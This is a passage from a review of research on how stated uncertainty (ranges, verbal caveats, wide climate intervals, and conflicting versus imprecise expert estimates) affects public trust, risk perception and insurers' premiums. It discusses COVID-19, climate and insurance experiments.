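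This experiment is closer to the subject of risk estimates than the unemployment ones are, because 17% is the probability of a harm. The effects were nevertheless smaller:

| Effect in standard deviations, compared with "about 17%" | Range | Unquantified caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | +0.13 | +0.28 |
| Trust in the number | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| Trust in the source | about −0.04 | −0.09 |

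The range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on the seven-point scale, and the caveat lowered it by 0.26. The wording explained 0.6% of the variation in that trust, while differences between countries explained about 8%.

The range lowered trust in the source by an estimated 0.06 points (confidence interval from a fall of 0.12 to a rise of 0.01), and the caveat lowered it by an estimated 0.12 points (confidence interval from a fall of 0.06 to a fall of 0.19). Only the caveat's effect was significant, but the intervals overlap, and the two wordings differed less than the significance results suggest. Both effects are so small that a health agency would be unlikely to notice them.

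Kerr and colleagues found that the wording's effect on trust in the number varied little between countries, except in South Korea, where the range lowered trust more than elsewhere. South Koreans score highly on an index of how uncomfortable people in a society feel with uncertainty, but this alone does not seem to explain the difference, because the Japanese and the French also score highly and did not react in the same way.

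A second study tested whether uncertainty reduces trust more for forecasts than for facts. It might, because the future is less certain, or it might reduce trust less, because people may not expect forecasters to know the future. In May 2020, 2,309 British adults read either the average number of COVID-19 deaths per day over the past week or a projection for the coming week. The past figure was "about 555", with a range of 439 to 698. The projection was "about 591", with a much wider range of 371 to 1,081. Kerr and colleagues used real estimates to avoid misleading people during a pandemic, so they could not make the two ranges equally wide.

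Participants who saw no range or caveat rated the projection as more uncertain than the past figure (3.99 against 3.72), but they did not trust it less. The wording affected trust in much the same way for the projection and the past figure. Across both, average trust in the number was 4.12 when it appeared alone, 4.23 with the range and 3.76 with the caveat. The caveat reduced trust significantly (*d* = 0.25), but the small increase with the range was not significant. Neither the range nor the caveat significantly affected trust in the people who had produced the number.

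The result for the range is weaker because readers who saw it did not think the number was any more uncertain than readers who saw the plain figure did. The uncertainty ratings were 3.70 and 3.72 for past deaths, and 3.94 and 3.99 for the projection. Perhaps readers in the middle of a pandemic already assumed that such figures were rough, and the ranges were no wider than they had expected. In that case, the study is good evidence that people tolerate ranges. But readers may instead have skipped over the brackets. If so, the study is very little evidence of tolerance, because a range they did not take in could not have lowered their trust.

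### A range that lowered trust in scientists

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, got a less encouraging result for ranges in *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (2020). They ran five survey experiments with more than 6,000 American adults in May and June 2020, according to Cornell University's *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020). The experiments tested how politicians and the media affected support for science in general and for using COVID-19 models to decide on lockdowns and reopening.

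In one part of the study, participants read a projection of future COVID-19 deaths, given as either a range or a single number. According to Kerr and colleagues, those who saw the range expressed less general trust in scientists. Kreps and Kriner wrote that a range might be "more intellectually honest" but that it came "at a cost of eroding public confidence".

This is surprising partly because a single sentence in a survey should influence opinions of the number in it more than opinions of scientists in general. In the third and fourth experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, no wording significantly affected trust in government statistics in general, even when it lowered trust in the figure itself.

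The use of a forecast by Kreps and Kriner does not by itself explain the difference, because Kerr and colleagues also used projected deaths and found no loss of trust. Americans also probably don't dislike ranges more than other people do, since the range did not lower trust in the number by an unusual amount among the 702 American participants in the 12-country study.

By May, the politics had changed. Governors were deciding whether to reopen their states, and politicians were attacking the models. Kreps and Kriner found that when participants read a quotation in which Andrew Cuomo, the Democratic governor of New York, disparaged the models, support for using them to guide reopening fell by 13%. Criticism from Republicans had little effect, apparently because people expected it. Dolan (2020), in *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models — but not Republican criticism — erodes public trust*,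 reports that Republican criticism even increased support for the models among Democrats. People who had heard for weeks that the models were unreliable may have taken a range as confirmation of this.

The migration experiment is evidence against this explanation, since the range did little harm there and people's opinions of immigration made no difference. But the argument about COVID-19 models was partly over whether scientists could predict anything, and a range is directly relevant to that question, whereas the argument about migration was over whether it was desirable.

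Whether a range replaces a single number or accompanies it may also matter. According to Kerr and colleagues, Kreps and Kriner's participants saw a range instead of a single number, while participants in Kerr and colleagues' own study saw both. When van der Bles and colleagues removed the best estimate from the unemployment article, trust in the number fell by about half a point. Kerr and colleagues also cite Kreps and Kriner's study among research suggesting that people may trust very wide ranges less. A wide range with no best estimate gives readers little to use, and they may reasonably wonder what the scientists know. This explanation fits the other experiments best, although nobody has tested it by showing the same projected deaths with and without a best estimate in the same political climate.

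Researchers disagree on how to classify Kreps and Kriner's study. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, list it among studies in which disclosing uncertainty does not necessarily lower trust, whereas Kerr and colleagues cite it for the opposite result. The reason may be that Kreps and Kriner tested several kinds of message. Kreps said that leaders and the media could acknowledge the uncertainty in models without "undermining confidence in science". If a general acknowledgement did not lower trust but a numerical range did, their results are the opposite of those of van der Bles and colleagues, who found that describing uncertainty in words lowered trust more than giving it in numbers.

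Kreps and Kriner also found an advantage in leaving uncertainty out, at least at first. Messages that emphasised the most alarming projections and the consequences of inaction increased support for using models to guide policy by 21%, mainly among people who knew less about science. Officials who want public support quickly therefore have an incentive to give a single frightening number, but Kreps and Kriner warn that this may cause a backlash if the number turns out to be wrong.

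### Why a caveat may cost more than a range

A caveat contains less information than a range. Someone who reads that 17% "could be somewhat higher or lower" has to guess whether this means 15 to 19% or 5 to 50%, while a range of "10% to 34%" makes clear that the researchers consider 50% implausible. If people who read the caveat imagine a wide range, they should think the number more uncertain and trust it less. Consistent with this, an exploratory analysis of the migration experiment by van der Bles and colleagues found that stating uncertainty no longer affected trust after controlling for how uncertain people thought the number was. The analysis cannot establish the direction of causation, however, because people who distrust a number for some other reason may also call it uncertain.

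The second experiment fits this account only in part. If the problem were that readers had imagined a wide range, "slightly higher or lower" should have reassured them and "a lot higher or lower" should have alarmed them. On average across the verbal and numerical versions, readers did trust both the number and its source slightly more with the smallest uncertainty than with the original amount. But the largest uncertainty did not significantly lower trust compared with the original amount, and the amount of uncertainty did not significantly affect how uncertain the number seemed. Readers seem to have reacted more to the mention of uncertainty than to its size.

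That might be because the caveat was more noticeable. It took up a whole sentence and contained the word "uncertainty", while the ranges were a few figures in brackets. Participants then had to say how "certain or uncertain" the number was, so those who had read the caveat may simply have repeated it.

One version of the unemployment article avoided the word "uncertainty" by saying that "there is a range around this figure: could be somewhat higher or lower". This version lowered trust in the number by 0.37 points, which was not a significant fall. The version with the word lowered it by about half a point, which was significant. The difference between the two falls is far too small to show that the word itself reduced trust. A better test would put the range in a full sentence that also says the figure is uncertain, but none of these experiments did this.

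Van der Bles and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that a range makes the source look more competent. Statisticians who give a range have evidently studied their errors, while those who say only that the figure may be wrong could be hiding how little they know. If so, a caveat should lower trust more than its effect on perceived uncertainty would predict. In the researchers' pooled results, the caveat raised perceived uncertainty about twice as much as the range did, but lowered trust in the number almost four times as much. In the 12-country study, though, both effects were about twice the range's. So the evidence that a range earns extra trust for its precision is mixed.

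Kerr and colleagues mention ambiguity aversion as a possible cause, since the caveat is the more ambiguous of the two messages. But ambiguity aversion is a preference between options, such as Ellsberg's urns, and nobody in these experiments chose between options. A person can rate a vague figure as unreliable without disliking ambiguity, because the figure is less reliable for somebody who wants to know the number.

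Not every caveat lowers trust. Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment in which warning that an estimate of the UK's gross domestic product was "likely to be revised as updated information becomes available" had no effect on trust in the source. In another experiment they cite, scientists lost trust by saying they were "not exactly sure" how effective a flu vaccine would be. The first caveat describes a routine procedure and implies that a better figure is coming, while the second expresses uncertainty about a vaccine people may have to take.

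Adding a caveat to a range can also cancel the benefit of giving one. Stanford University (2019) describes a study of climate predictions in which scientists could gain credibility by giving a likely range of outcomes. Jon Krosnick, one of the researchers, said they might lose that gain if they also acknowledged that nobody could quantify the full extent of the consequences.

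## How readers interpret wide climate ranges

Climate scientists cannot predict exactly how far the sea will rise this century, so they usually publish a range and must choose its width. Suppose they expect a rise of 40 cm and are 90% sure of a rise between 20 and 60 cm. If their uncertainty follows a bell curve, the chance of a rise between 30 and 50 cm is only 59%. The wider range is much more likely to be right but less useful to a town choosing the height of a sea wall. Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues (2019), in *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals are more likely but perceived to be less certain*, give an extreme example. A forecast that tomorrow's temperature in Oslo will be between −35 and +35°C is almost certain to be right, but it is too wide to help a visitor decide what to pack.

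People often prefer the more informative estimate even when it is wrong. In one experiment, participants compared an estimate of 140 to 150 with one of 50 to 300. They knew the true answer was 159, which only the wider range included, yet 90% preferred the narrower one.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, often widens a range so that it can express high certainty. In 2013, for example, it said the sea would "very likely" rise faster this century than it did from 1971 to 2010, which means by more than about 20 cm. For one emissions scenario it gave a narrower range of 26 to 55 cm, but called this only "likely". Løhre and colleagues tested whether readers also see wider ranges as more certain.

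### Which range sounds more certain

In five experiments, 923 people, mostly American online workers and British students, read forecasts from two fictional teams of climate scientists. For example, one team predicted that sea level would rise by 20 to 60 cm by 2100, and the other predicted 30 to 50 cm. Some participants judged which forecast "conveys more uncertainty" or "conveys more certainty", and others judged which was more likely, or more certain, to be correct.

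Most people thought the wide range conveyed more uncertainty, but they disagreed about which range was more likely to be correct. The narrow range cannot be more likely to be correct, however good the team behind it, because any rise between 30 and 50 cm is also between 20 and 60 cm. Yet in the experiments with three possible answers, only about 40% of participants chose the wide range as more likely to be correct, and 25% chose the narrow one. Most of the others said the two were equally likely to be correct, which makes sense only if they were sure the rise would fall within the narrow range, because both forecasts would then be correct.

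In the fourth experiment, the researchers removed the "equal" option, and a majority chose the wide range as more certain to be correct. But most participants who were asked about uncertainty said the wide range conveyed more of it. These answers are compatible, because "certain" can describe either a forecast's chance of being right or how much the forecaster knows. People who see a wide range as a sign of ignorance aren't necessarily misjudging probability.

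However, participants did see the team that gave the wide range as less expert. In the fourth experiment, they rated each team's knowledge, experience and expertise. For the temperature forecasts, Løhre and colleagues report average ratings of 3.79 for the team with the narrow range and 2.82 for the team with the wide one, a gap of more than one standard deviation. Width mattered far less in the unemployment experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, probably because their participants had no second range to compare. Participants in the climate experiment saw two ranges side by side, as an official briefed by two agencies might, and had little else to judge the teams by.

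In the sixth experiment, Løhre and colleagues explained to 105 students in Oslo that a wide range leaves the outcome more uncertain but is more certain to be correct. The students then rated how intuitive, natural, appealing, logical and complicated each idea was. They preferred the first idea, but only by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale. Students who scored higher on tests of numeracy or reflection did not prefer either idea more strongly than others did.

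Løhre and Teigen (2017) had already studied the same confusion in five experiments, reported in *Probabilities Associated with Precise and Vague Forecasts*. In some, participants read forecasts made with high or low confidence and filled in a range for each. In others, they read precise forecasts, such as a warming of 3 to 4°C, or vague ones, such as 2 to 6°C, and said how confident the forecaster would be.

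Some participants gave the wide ranges higher probabilities, as logic requires, while others gave them lower ones. The correct answer was somewhat more common among people who could compare a wide and a narrow forecast directly. Among those who saw only one kind, the opposite answer was slightly more common. Comparison seems to help people see that a wide range is more likely to be right, even though it also encourages them to conclude that the team behind the wide range knows less. According to Teigen, the participants who associated narrow ranges with high probabilities were the less numerate ones.

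An obvious remedy is to state the probability with the range. Løhre and colleagues cite a later study in which most people said that a wide range with a 90% probability was more certain than a narrow range with a 50% probability. Løhre and colleagues' own experiments showed participants ranges without probabilities, so their results may exaggerate the problem for IPCC reports, which often state probabilities.

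Words are less reliable than numbers for this purpose. In a lecture on his research, *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, Teigen (2025) describes an experiment in which people found a plain statement, such as "Jack has two cars", more believable than the same statement described as certain. He suggests that mentioning certainty implies that somebody has doubted the statement, or that it is a judgment rather than a fact. An agency that emphasises its certainty about a wide range could therefore make readers more suspicious.

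Løhre and colleagues suggest publishing two ranges, a narrow one for readers who want information and a wide one for readers who want to be sure the range includes the true value. For the sea-level forecast above, the two ranges would be "30 to 50 cm (59% chance), 20 to 60 cm (90% chance)". They acknowledge that this further complicates a complicated subject, and they did not test the idea.

### What people assume about values inside a range

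Two readers can trust the same range equally and still expect different outcomes. One may assume that values near the middle are the most likely, while the other treats every value as equally likely. If the range is symmetrical, both readers get the same average. But if an engineer puts a dam's risk of failure at "5%, range 1 to 20%", a reader who spreads the probability evenly gets an average of 10.5%, about twice the engineer's best estimate.

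Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015), in *At Home on the Range?*, ran three studies of how people imagine values are distributed within a range, and found that this varied a lot from person to person. Participants who were more numerate, or who saw a best estimate along with the range, were more likely to imagine something like a bell curve. Simple graphics made people's interpretations more alike. The results were similar whether the range described a probability or an outcome, so these findings from forecasts probably also apply to risk ranges.

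The effect of a best estimate may help explain some earlier results. Han and colleagues' participants had no indication that a colon cancer risk of 9% was more likely than one of 13%. Someone who thinks all values in the range are equally likely has more reason to worry about the upper end than someone who imagines a bell curve. The same difference may partly explain why ranges for unemployment seemed to reduce trust less when they came with a best estimate.

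Even a stated best estimate and probability do not guarantee a bell-shaped reading. Rinne and Mazzocco (2013), in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, gave 200 American students the average annual rainfall of fictional towns and a range around it. In one case, the average was 30 inches and there was a 95% chance that a year's total would be within 12 inches of it. The students then estimated the chance that next year's rainfall would be within 3, 6 or 9 inches of the average. The correct answers, assuming a bell curve, differ considerably from those of someone who spreads the 95% evenly:

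| Distance from the average | Bell curve | Even spread |
|---|---|---|
| Within 3 inches | 38% | 24% |
| Within 6 inches | 68% | 48% |
| Within 9 inches | 86% | 71% |

The students also saw narrower ranges with probabilities of 90%, 75% and 60%. All four ranges implied the same bell curve, so students should have given the same answers each time. But they were more likely to imagine an even spread, or a bell curve that was too wide, when they saw the 95% range than when they saw a more moderate one, such as the 75% range. A range that is almost certain to include the truth can therefore make readers think the outcome is more uncertain than it is.

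Rinne and Mazzocco found that more numerate students gave more accurate answers overall but were also more likely to imagine an even spread. This seems to contradict Dieckmann and colleagues. One possible explanation is that the students had less than 20 seconds for each answer, so those who were good with numbers used simple proportions. They would then assign half of the 95% to half of the 12-inch distance, as an even spread implies. If so, numerate readers may do better when they have time to think about the shape of the distribution.

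People interpret a range more easily when they can see the shape of its distribution. Teigen describes a study in which participants saw a bar chart of possible highway costs. The central costs, from 100 to 110 million dollars, had a 16% probability, and 79% of participants called them likely. Few called the costs at either end likely, although each end also had a probability of about 16%.

Participants in that study also interpreted "likely" more narrowly than the IPCC does. When they chose a likely range of costs, they picked values in the middle, and even the three most central bars covered only 42% of the probability. The IPCC uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66%, which would require a wider range. Readers may think the outer parts of the IPCC's range are unlikely, or may take its width as a sign that the scientists know less than they actually do.

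### Readers who put the likely value where they want it

If a range doesn't show which values are more likely, readers can favor the values that suit them. For instance, given a forecast of "20 to 60 cm", a person who opposes limits on emissions could assume the result will probably be about 25 cm, while an environmental campaigner could assume about 55 cm. Neither would have to reject the forecast or distrust the scientists.

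Members of Dieckmann's group later ran two studies of this kind of *motivated reasoning*, in which people's wishes influence how they interpret evidence. Participants' motivations and worldviews affected which values within an ambiguous range they thought likely. Differences in numeracy and general reasoning ability did not explain the effect. It weakened, but did not necessarily disappear, when the researchers made the correct interpretation of the range clear.

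People's opinions made no significant difference in the migration experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, but it measured trust in the figure, not which values people thought likely. It also gave a best estimate, which left less room for interpretation. Two groups could report the same trust in a range and still use it to support opposite conclusions, which a study of trust alone would miss.

Motivated reasoning also complicates the finding that many people focus on the worst case. Viscusi and colleagues asked about diseases, so their participants had no political reason to prefer a low estimate. On a subject such as climate change, some readers may focus on the lower end of a range because the upper end would require policies they dislike. The average response could then hide growing disagreement.

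### Sea-level rise with a best and a worst case

Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019), in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions*, tested whether a climate range can increase trust. They showed a representative national sample of Americans predictions about how global warming would affect sea level. Everyone read a most likely estimate, and the researchers varied what came with it:

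- nothing else (the control group)
- a worst case
- a best case and a worst case, as in "as little as 1 foot, or as much as 4 feet"
- a best case and a worst case, with an admission that storm surges make the full effects impossible to predict

People who read both the best and the worst case trusted the scientists more than the control group did and were more willing to accept their message. People who read only the worst case showed neither benefit. The admission about storm surges undermined the benefit of giving both cases. These findings held regardless of education and political party.

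This is better evidence for the EPA's prediction about openness and public confidence than anything in the butydin or unemployment experiments, but it applies only to ranges that give both a best and a worst case. Giving only the worst case also expresses uncertainty, so it should have helped too if people simply rewarded scientists for being open. Readers may suspect that scientists who mention only the worst case are trying to frighten them, and think those who also give a best case are being fair. Howe and colleagues' results fit this explanation but do not establish it.

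The result for storm surges is harder to interpret. *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?* attributes it to the additional uncertainty about damage that nobody can predict. But the admission also introduced another danger, since storms can make the effects of a higher sea worse. It was also about damage rather than the height of the water, which the range covered. People may have reacted to the bad news, or decided that a range for sea level did not answer the question they cared about. Researchers could separate these explanations by describing the same storm damage to another group with a best and a worst case.

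According to Stanford University, Lauren Howe, who led the study, suggests that scientists emphasise uncertainty "that has predictable bounds" and avoid overwhelming the public with factors nobody can quantify. This would probably protect trust in the short term. But if storm surges cause much of the damage, a coastal town that hears only about the 1-to-4-foot range could build its defences too low. Scientists could at least say which effects the range leaves out and share what they know about them.

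### When a range is more credible than a single number

It is still unclear why a range increased trust in Howe and colleagues' study but not in most of the experiments on news statistics. One possible explanation is that people expect a government to know how many people are out of work, but don't expect anyone to know the exact height of the sea a century from now. Teigen cites other experiments in which people trusted ranges more than single numbers in weather forecasts and climate projections.

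Rude, Fox and Hershfield (2023) tested this explanation directly in *Evaluating Point and Range Predictions Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*. They distinguish *epistemic* uncertainty, which more knowledge could remove, from *aleatory* uncertainty, which comes from chance. In their first study, 299 online participants compared one adviser's prediction that an investment would be worth $6,000 in ten years with another's prediction of $5,000 to $7,000. Participants said which estimate was more credible, accurate, careful, honest and realistic, and rated how knowable the outcome was in advance and how much it depended on chance.

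The more random people thought an outcome was, the more they preferred a range. The correlation was 0.43 for an investment's return, 0.36 for contractors' bids and 0.35 for climate projections. People who think scientists can calculate the climate may therefore see a range as a failure to calculate it, while people who think the climate is partly random may see a single number as overconfident.

Rude and colleagues also tried to change people's beliefs about chance, because correlations do not show that those beliefs caused the preference. They showed 700 people a company's past share price, either as a price or as a series of relative changes, which looks more random. Participants then assessed five job candidates who had predicted next month's price. One predicted $575, and the others gave ranges, the narrowest being $565 to $585 and the widest $495 to $655. Participants who had seen the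 relative changes preferred somewhat wider ranges than those who had seen the price, and would have hired candidates who gave them. In two further experiments, about court settlements and weight loss, articles that described the outcome as random also shifted preferences towards the range, though the evidence was weaker.

A basketball experiment shows that people can find a range too wide even when the outcome is random. Rude and colleagues asked 199 people to rate five spectators who had given the total score of a game. For a game that had already taken place, spectators who gave wider ranges got worse ratings, as one would expect if they had forgotten the score. For a game later that day, moderate ranges got the best ratings. A prediction of exactly 203 points seemed too precise, and "140 to 260" seemed too vague. Rude (2026) explains that when an outcome seems knowable, precision shows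 how confident an expert is, but when it seems random, a reasonable range shows that the expert understands how much it can vary.

This would explain why Løhre and colleagues' participants saw the teams that gave narrow ranges as more expert, if they thought better science could settle how far the sea will rise. But telling some of them that the ranges covered "different parts of the world", which should have made the width seem like natural variation, did not change which range they chose as more certain or more likely to be correct. The hint was only a few words long, and participants may have missed it. They were also choosing between two ranges, not between a range and a single number.

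Readers with experience of a subject may be better at judging how precise a forecast can be. In a survey described in *The Superficial Precision of Point Forecasts* (2023), sophisticated investors read a hypothetical company announcement containing both a range and a single-number forecast of earnings. They overwhelmingly found the range more credible, and they found it more informative. The same research found that companies often give single-number forecasts when uncertainty is high, so these investors may have had good reason not to treat a precise figure as evidence that managers know what earnings will be.

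## Shared uncertainty and expert disagreement

The same span of risk estimates can come from imprecision or from conflict. Suppose an insurer asks two firms for the yearly chance that a flood will severely damage a house. The same two figures could reach the insurer in either of these forms:

- Both firms put the chance somewhere between 0.5% and 2%.
- One firm puts it at 0.5% and the other at 2%.

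The first case involves imprecision and the second involves conflict. In both cases, an insurer who trusts the firms equally has no reason to favour the higher or lower figure. But in the second, neither firm thinks a middle value such as 1.25% is correct, and at least one of them must be wrong.

In *Conflict aversion*, Smithson (1999) found across three studies that people generally preferred two vague but consistent messages over two conflicting ones, even when both pairs were equally informative. Participants also considered the conflicting sources less credible. When the outcomes were bad, however, participants split almost evenly between the two pairs. Since risk estimates concern bad outcomes, conflict among experts might harm their reputation more than it reduces people's willingness to act on what they say.

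### What insurers charged

Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, compared shared uncertainty with expert disagreement in a study of 80 people who worked for American insurance companies, about two thirds of them actuaries. Participants imagined that their company covered 1,000 homes and would pay $100,000 for each one severely damaged. Two modelling firms had estimated the yearly chance of such damage. The firms either agreed on 1%, agreed on a range of 0.5 to 2%, or disagreed, with one confident of 0.5% and the other of 2%.

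Each participant priced flood, hurricane and fire cover and saw a different form of estimate for each, in a random combination. They gave the lowest premium they would charge, leaving out administrative costs. These are the averages for a one-year policy (geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers):

| | Agreed 1% | Agreed 0.5 to 2% | 0.5% against 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
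| Fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
| All three | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |

Premiums were 25% higher when experts agreed on a range, and 30% higher when they disagreed, than when they agreed on 1%. Both increases were statistically significant, and Cabantous and colleagues concluded that insurers are averse to ambiguity.

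The averages are weaker evidence of this than they look. The midpoint of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, which is 25% above 1%, so an insurer who simply averaged the two figures would have raised the premium by a quarter even without disliking ambiguity. Cabantous and colleagues tried to allow for this by subtracting the expected claim at the midpoint from each premium, and still found larger margins under ambiguity. But they put that expected claim at $1,125, when 1.25% of $100,000 is $1,250. With the correct figure, the average margin was 63% of the expected claim for the agreed 1%, 69% for the range and 66% for the disagreement.

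The median premiums are better evidence of aversion. They were $1,000 when the firms agreed on 1%, $1,500 when they agreed on a range and $1,925 when they disagreed. A typical insurer charged exactly the expected claim when the risk was known, but treated the agreed range like a known risk of 1.5% and the disagreement like one of 1.9%. In the weighting model, the last two premiums correspond to weights of about 0.67 and 0.95 on the upper end. At least half of the insurers who faced a disagreement charged roughly as much as they would have if the more pessimistic firm were right, or more.

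On average, insurers charged 4.5% more for conflict than for imprecision, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They charged 8.5% more for floods and 14% more for hurricanes, but neither difference was significant. For fire, they charged 8% less under conflict, and 29% less per year when the policy ran for 20 years. Both were significant, the first only just (p = 0.049).

The reversal for fire is tentative. Cabantous and colleagues had predicted the opposite, only 25 to 29 insurers priced fire cover in each condition, and the median one-year fire premium was $1,500 for both the range and the disagreement. They suggest that insurers worry more about floods and hurricanes because these can be catastrophic, and that insurers already have good records of house fires. The records might explain why premiums fell, because an insurer whose own claims suggested a low fire risk could side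 with the firm that said 0.5%, but could not do so when both firms gave the same range.

An insurer also has a business reason to charge more for conflict, apart from any dislike of it. Suppose house fires are independent of one another. With a known risk of 1%, the company should expect about 10 damaged homes out of 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 3. If one of the two firms is exactly right, and each is equally likely to be, the expected number is 12.5, but the actual number will probably be near 5 or near 20, and the standard deviation is about 8. If every value from 0.5 to 2% is equally likely, the standard deviation is about 6. A cautious company should therefore charge most under conflict. This reasoning applies best to fire, because floods and hurricanes damage many homes at once whatever their probability. Yet fire was the only hazard for which insurers charged less under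 conflict.

### What insurers concluded about the firms

Before naming a premium, insurers rated the firms and their estimates. Their answers about fire differed a great deal between the three conditions:

| Share of insurers pricing fire cover | Agreed 1% | Agreed 0.5 to 2% | 0.5% against 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought the firms competent | 100% | 79% | 60% |
| Thought at least one firm had not done its work very well | 15% | 17% | 44% |
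| Thought the estimate was highly difficult to make | 38% | 69% | 68% |
| Saw something unusual in the estimates | 15% | 48% | 72% |

Insurers blamed the firms more when the firms disagreed than when they agreed on a range, as Cabantous and colleagues had predicted. But about as many insurers thought the task was difficult in one case as in the other, so they didn't treat bad work and a hard problem as mutually exclusive explanations.

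For the other two hazards, disagreement did not significantly lower the firms' perceived competence. All 29 insurers who saw the firms disagree about floods called the estimate highly difficult, compared with 8% of those who saw them agree on 1%. For hurricanes, 52% of insurers saw something unusual when both firms gave the precise figure of 1%, compared with 46% when the firms disagreed and 32% when they agreed on a range. The hurricane differences could be due to chance, but they fit the idea that people judge an estimate by how much precision they think is possible. Insurers with long records of house fires expect two competent firms to arrive at the same number, but they may find it odd if two hurricane models produce the same one.

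Insurers' doubts about the firms did not translate directly into higher premiums. Insurers thought worst of the firms when the firms disagreed about fire risk, yet for fire they charged lower premiums when given conflicting estimates than when given a range.

The comparison is harder to interpret because the two texts also differed in how confident the firms were. In the imprecision text, both firms recognised that a precise estimate was difficult, whereas in the conflict text they had "a strong disagreement" and each was confident of its own number. Insurers may have marked the disagreeing firms down for overconfidence as well as for disagreeing. A fairer comparison would have had the firms disagree modestly, with each admitting that the other could be right.

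### How people combine estimates that differ

The shoppers in Viscusi and colleagues' experiment also saw two pollution studies that each gave one precise figure, and the figures conflicted. Some shoppers adopted one figure and ignored the other.

Viscusi and colleagues found that more people relied on a single study when they knew which was newer. When a study finding 110 cases of nerve disease per million came first and one finding 240 came later, 23 of 94 people treated the risk as 240, and the average answer was 197. When the order was reversed, 18 of 74 people treated the risk as 110, and the average was 159. Giving the newer study more weight is reasonable, since it may well have been better, but the people who adopted its figure gave the older study no weight. Nobody saw a single range of 110 to 240 that both studies supported, so the experiment cannot show whether conflict is worse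 than imprecision.

People may also side with whichever expert sounds certain. In one experiment, 61 French engineering students considered a hypothetical loss of €1,000. Two experts either agreed that its probability was 10%, agreed on a range of 0 to 20%, or disagreed, with one saying 0% and the other 20%. The sure loss that students considered equally bad averaged €146 when the experts agreed on 10%, €221 when they agreed on the range and €102 when they disagreed. After adjusting for how the students responded to known probabilities, the researchers found that they treated the range like a known risk of 19% and the disagreement like one of 6%.

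Here conflict made a risk seem smaller, which is the opposite of conflict aversion. The researchers attribute this to students giving extra weight to the certainty of an expert who says 0%, because that estimate rules the loss out. In the insurance experiment, no firm ruled the loss out, and even the optimistic one estimated the risk at 0.5%.

A second experiment, with 61 students in Rotterdam, supports this only in part. The students again treated the agreed range of 0 to 20% as equivalent to a higher known risk, 16%, while the known risk they treated as equivalent to the disagreement was not significantly different from 10%. The students also gave their best estimates of the probability. When the experts said 0% and 20%, these estimates did not differ from 10%, so the students did not seem to believe the certain expert more. When the experts said 80% and 100%, the average estimate was 91%,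 barely above the midpoint of 90%. The difference for small risks in Rotterdam seems to have come mainly from a dislike of the agreed range rather than from a belief that the certain expert was right.

### Sea-level forecasts that conflict, overlap or agree

Real forecasts are often both imprecise and conflicting, because each expert gives a range and the ranges differ. Researchers tested this mixture with 130 students at two New York universities, who read about the need to raise ports in southern California. Two scientists forecast how far the sea would rise there over 50 years. Every student saw three pairs of forecasts, in random order, and each pair covered the same span of 10 to 40 inches. After each pair, the students gave their own best estimate, a range of likely values and a rating of their confidence from 1 to 7:

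| The two forecasts | Average width of students' range | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both 10 to 40 inches | 23.3 inches | 4.28 |
| 10 inches and 40 inches | 21.7 inches | 3.78 |
| 10 to 25 inches and 25 to 40 inches | 20.1 inches | 3.98 |

Students' best estimates were close to 25 inches for all three pairs, but their ranges were narrower than the experts' 30-inch span, especially for the mixed pair. Perhaps they concentrated on 25 inches because it was the only value both scientists allowed. Students were least confident when the experts conflicted, yet they gave a narrower range then than when the experts were imprecise, so they didn't express their doubts by widening the range.

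At the end, the students saw all three pairs together and rated them on eight qualities. They found the agreed range the most credible, complete and likely to be accurate, and the two conflicting numbers the least. The mixed pair came in between. They even found the agreed range the least ambiguous, although this difference was the smallest. Their ratings of the pairs differed on every quality except precision.

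Students reacted this way even though each text explained that the scientists might differ because they were unsure what values to put into their models. Students also answered similarly whether the scientists had used the same model or different ones. Explaining that scientists disagree for legitimate technical reasons may do little to counter the bad impression that disagreement makes, but the experiment could not test this directly because every group read the explanation.

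A larger study of 937 people, mostly from a national online panel, varied how two differing ranges related to each other. Some people saw ranges that overlapped, such as 10 to 30 and 20 to 40 inches, or one range inside the other. Others saw ranges that only touched or had a gap between them. People rated overlapping and nested ranges much like an agreed range, and touching or separate ranges much like two conflicting numbers. Two agencies that publish different ranges may therefore still seem to agree if the ranges overlap. If each gave only its best estimate, they would seem to disagree.

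People's own best estimates in this study fell below the 25-inch midpoint, by 2.2 inches when the scientists agreed on a range and by 3.7 inches when they gave two conflicting numbers. So conflict moved people slightly towards the less alarming forecast, whereas it had moved the typical insurer towards the more alarming one. The researchers suggest that people may suspect scientists who forecast a large rise of being alarmist. If so, sceptics about climate change should show the effect more strongly, but neither participants' politics nor their beliefs about the climate made a difference.

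### Whether people need to see both forms

In the sea-level studies, every participant saw experts agree and conflict in turn, then compared the two directly. The difference in responses may be smaller among people who see only one, as most readers of a published estimate do.

In *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, Dan, Sanghvi and Levy (2025) used choices between gambles to compare how people respond to ranges and to conflicting sources. When people chose between a small sure amount and a larger uncertain one, a range and conflicting sources had the same effect. When they chose between a range and an otherwise identical conflict, they overwhelmingly avoided the conflict. Dan and colleagues suggest that people who see a conflict by itself treat it as a range, reading estimates of 25% and 75% from two sources as "25 to 75%".

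In May 2020, researchers asked 805 Australians to choose between two hypothetical COVID-19 treatments. One treatment had a 50% success rate in both of two medical experiments. For the other, half of the participants read that both experiments gave a range of 35 to 65%, and the rest read that one gave 35% and the other 65%. Both groups tended to prefer the treatment with the precise figure, but the preference was slightly stronger among those who saw the conflict, even though no one compared the conflict and the range directly. The conflict also lowered trust in the medical experiments more than the range did. When the text gave the share of patients who would remain ill rather than the share cured, people no longer clearly avoided the range, but they still avoided the conflict.

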